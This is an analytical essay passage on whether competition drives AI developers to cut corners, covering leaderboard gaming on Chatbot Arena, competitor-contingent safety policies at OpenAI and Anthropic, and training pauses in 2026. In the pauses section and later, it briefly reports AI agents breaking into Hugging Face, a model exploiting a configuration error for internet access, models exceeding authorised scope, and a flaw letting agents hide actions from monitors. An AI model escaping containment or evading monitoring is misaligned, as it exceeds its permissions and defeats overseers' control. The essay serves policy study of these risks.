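Critics use "cutting corners" for several kinds of conduct by AI companies. A developer that breaks a rule binding all its rivals, such as a legal duty to report test results, is cheating in much the same way as the participants in the experiments. A developer that games a ranking to make its product look better than it is does, in effect, the same thing. A developer that openly lowers its own safety standard isn't deceiving anyone, although its decision may do more harm than a lie would.

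There seems to be no proven public case of a frontier developer falsifying a safety test to beat a rival. This is only limited reassurance, because developers run many of these tests themselves. The best-documented case of anything like cheating involved a popularity ranking.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into a score for each model. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

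Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the operators let a few companies test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best score, a practice the official policy did not mention. From January to March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Including a separate leaderboard for models that handle images brings Meta's total to 43. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

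Publishing the best of several scores helps a company even if the versions are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. If a company enters 27 copies of one model and each score has a standard error of ten points, the best copy will score, on average, about 20 points above the model's true level. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

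A company that picks the better of two different versions may simply be offering people a better product. But a rival that can enter only one version may rank lower even if its models are better on average. A company that hides its weaker scores also resembles Felgenhauer's researcher, who hides failed experiments.

*Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (The Verge, April 2025) reported that the version of Llama 4 near the top of the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one Meta had released to the public. Meta had mentioned this in its launch material, and it replied that it experiments with all sorts of custom versions. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they changed the policy. This is the closest of the leaderboard cases to breaking a shared rule, although the rule was unclear.

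In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers and promised improvements but disputed some of their figures. It put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of that gap comes from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding their figure for "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the trained parameters but not everything else, brings the total to 38.6%.

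The operators also rejected the claim that private testing can add 100 points to a score. That number comes from a simulation, and the paper reports it inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The gaps of 17 and 38 points in the real test are better evidence, though they come from only two pairs of models. Some of the researchers had a stake in the result. They had entered models from Cohere, a smaller developer, and began the study after noticing that one of these appeared in fewer contests than proprietary models.

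Companies with more entries also collect more of the visitors' requests, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer could therefore climb the ranking without making a generally better model or breaking any rule. Nobody knows how these companies would have behaved without the ranking, so the case is only weak evidence that competition caused their conduct.

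### Safety standards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

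OpenAI's reasoning is probably that one company's safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is a version of Dewatripont and Tirole's replacement logic, and it will sometimes be correct. But OpenAI itself decides whether the clause's conditions hold, and it makes that decision when a rival's release gives it the most reason to say they do. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

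The new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI did roughly what the race models predict. But a shorter review isn't always less careful, since automated tests can replace some slow work.

Anthropic made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, originally committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

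Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

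This argument is stronger than the arms dealer's excuse that refusing to sell would change nothing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so the most careful team can make a disaster more likely by dropping out. But the argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it. Every developer can believe that about itself, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will pause.

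Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. People who joined or supported the company because of the pledge have a fair complaint. But unlike a contestant who secretly misreports a die roll, Anthropic announced the change, so governments, customers and rivals could respond to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for risk reports and external review, which could help outsiders notice lax safeguards but don't oblige the company to stop.

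### Pauses and delays in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each willingly gave up time in the AI race more than once, so commercial pressure does not always come first.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably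 stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said that the September pause hurt its competitive position. But each of these decisions followed evidence that OpenAI could not fully control its own models. An escaped agent can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, so the company also had selfish reasons to stop. This fits Han and colleagues' model, in which carelessness is no longer an advantage once a setback is likely enough.

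Outsiders could check only part of what OpenAI did during its September pause. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety evaluators, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

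In its first delay of the year, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic said in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

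*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause, and that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company three months ahead. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), so it probably lost less than six weeks of progress.

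The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products, including two models on 9 November. Both points are fair, but the newsletter also found the delay mentioned in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. A false statement in the prospectus could have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real, even if its length is hard to confirm.

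Amodei wants the law to slow every frontier developer. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed that companies give independent evaluators access similar to employees', that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for rivals, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators have started work.

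The second essay also proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new frontier model to build a better one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with exemptions for safety work. OpenAI responded the same day by calling for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, notes that a joint slowdown by rivals could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.

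Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. The delays are still evidence against the claim that no developer will ever slow down alone, though we can't observe how much longer the companies would have paused without rivals.

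### How the developers' situation compares with the experiments

The table lists the conditions that affected cheating in the experiments and field studies, with a rough judgement of what each implies for rule-breaking by frontier developers.

| Condition | Direction | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Large prize | More | The direction probably does, the size doesn't |
| Number of rivals | Unclear | Poorly |
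| Belief that rivals cut corners | More | Fairly well |
| Being behind | More | Partly |
| Low chance of detection | More | Well |
| Visibility | More if rank is public, less if conduct is | Partly |
| Harm to others | Less | Poorly |
| Decisions by organisations | More | Partly |

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, whereas most laboratory contestants competed for less than €50. Lying and sabotage increased in the laboratory when the gap between winners' and losers' prizes was larger, and the sumo evidence suggests that people also cheat for much larger rewards, so a larger gap probably tempts companies too. But a developer that falls behind may lose much less than the whole prize. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic's models went through a weak patch in the third quarter of 2026, yet its revenue still grew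 by 45% to $16.8 billion. He also reads the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. Managers who believe this will think coming first is worth far more than current revenues suggest.

The number of rivals doesn't reliably predict how much competitors cheat. When the prize is fixed, adding contestants mostly reduces the gain from lying, yet garages and transplant centres behaved worse when they had more competitors. AI developers, like transplant centres, are few enough to watch one another, but unlike the garages, they set their own prices. Their market is also still growing, so a new rival doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's reward.

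Developers' beliefs about each other give more reason to worry. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's defence of its new policy both refer to less careful rivals. Individuals responded in only some experiments to a rival's ability to lie, but groups, which are more like companies, responded strongly in Dannenberg and Khachatryan's experiment. However, the companies were explaining open policy changes, not secret violations. Blaming rivals is also convenient, and contestants in Dato and colleagues' experiment greatly overestimated how many others would lie.

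Weak contestants lied more than strong ones in several experiments, which suggests watching the developers that have fallen behind. There is only weak evidence of this pattern among the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the leaders when they paused, and a leader risks less by pausing. Meta entered the most private versions on the leaderboard, but Google, whose models had recently held first place, entered the second most. The developers are also much more closely matched than Schwieren and Weichselbaumer's students were. A company a few months behind can still hope to win, and the leader could soon be overtaken, so the pressure is unlikely to fall only on the weakest.

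Of the conditions linked to cheating in other settings, weak detection applies best to AI development. Developers test their own models, much as the garages, Chicago teachers and transplant centres controlled their own measurements. Singh and colleagues had to collect data on thousands of leaderboard contests to count the private model versions. METR and Redwood found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. Embedded evaluators should make violations easier to find if companies cannot restrict what the evaluators see or publish. But checking a model for dangerous behaviour is harder than repeating a school test, so even honest evaluators will miss some of it.

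Publicity could encourage or discourage misconduct. Public scoreboards had at most a small effect on cheating in Clark and colleagues' trivia contests, but a developer's rank matters to its investors and recruits, so the effect on developers may be larger. But people lied less when an experimenter could observe the truth, which is a reason to make companies publish their test results. Amodei argues that publicity can set off a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's market in which customers reward good conduct, though the evidence is his own account.

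Concern for victims should make developers more careful, but the effect may be small. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no experiment involved harm on anything like that scale. The laboratory evidence that people lie less when lying would hurt a bystander is weak, and concern for the neighbours did not stop garages from passing dirty cars. Harm that is uncertain and spread over many people may have little influence on a company's daily decisions, even if the total is large. Developers can also cite the same harm as a reason to stay in the race, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge.

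Companies decide as groups, and Dannenberg and Khachatryan's groups cheated much more when they competed with each other. Wu and Bayer's managers usually chose to cheat when they were not liable, so a developer whose executives bear no personal liability may be at particular risk of cheating. But a large company has employees who can object, leak documents or leave. UA.News reports that in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. A few students who meet for an hour in a laboratory have much less reason to fear that a colleague will object or expose them, so their behaviour may exaggerate how readily a company would break a rule.
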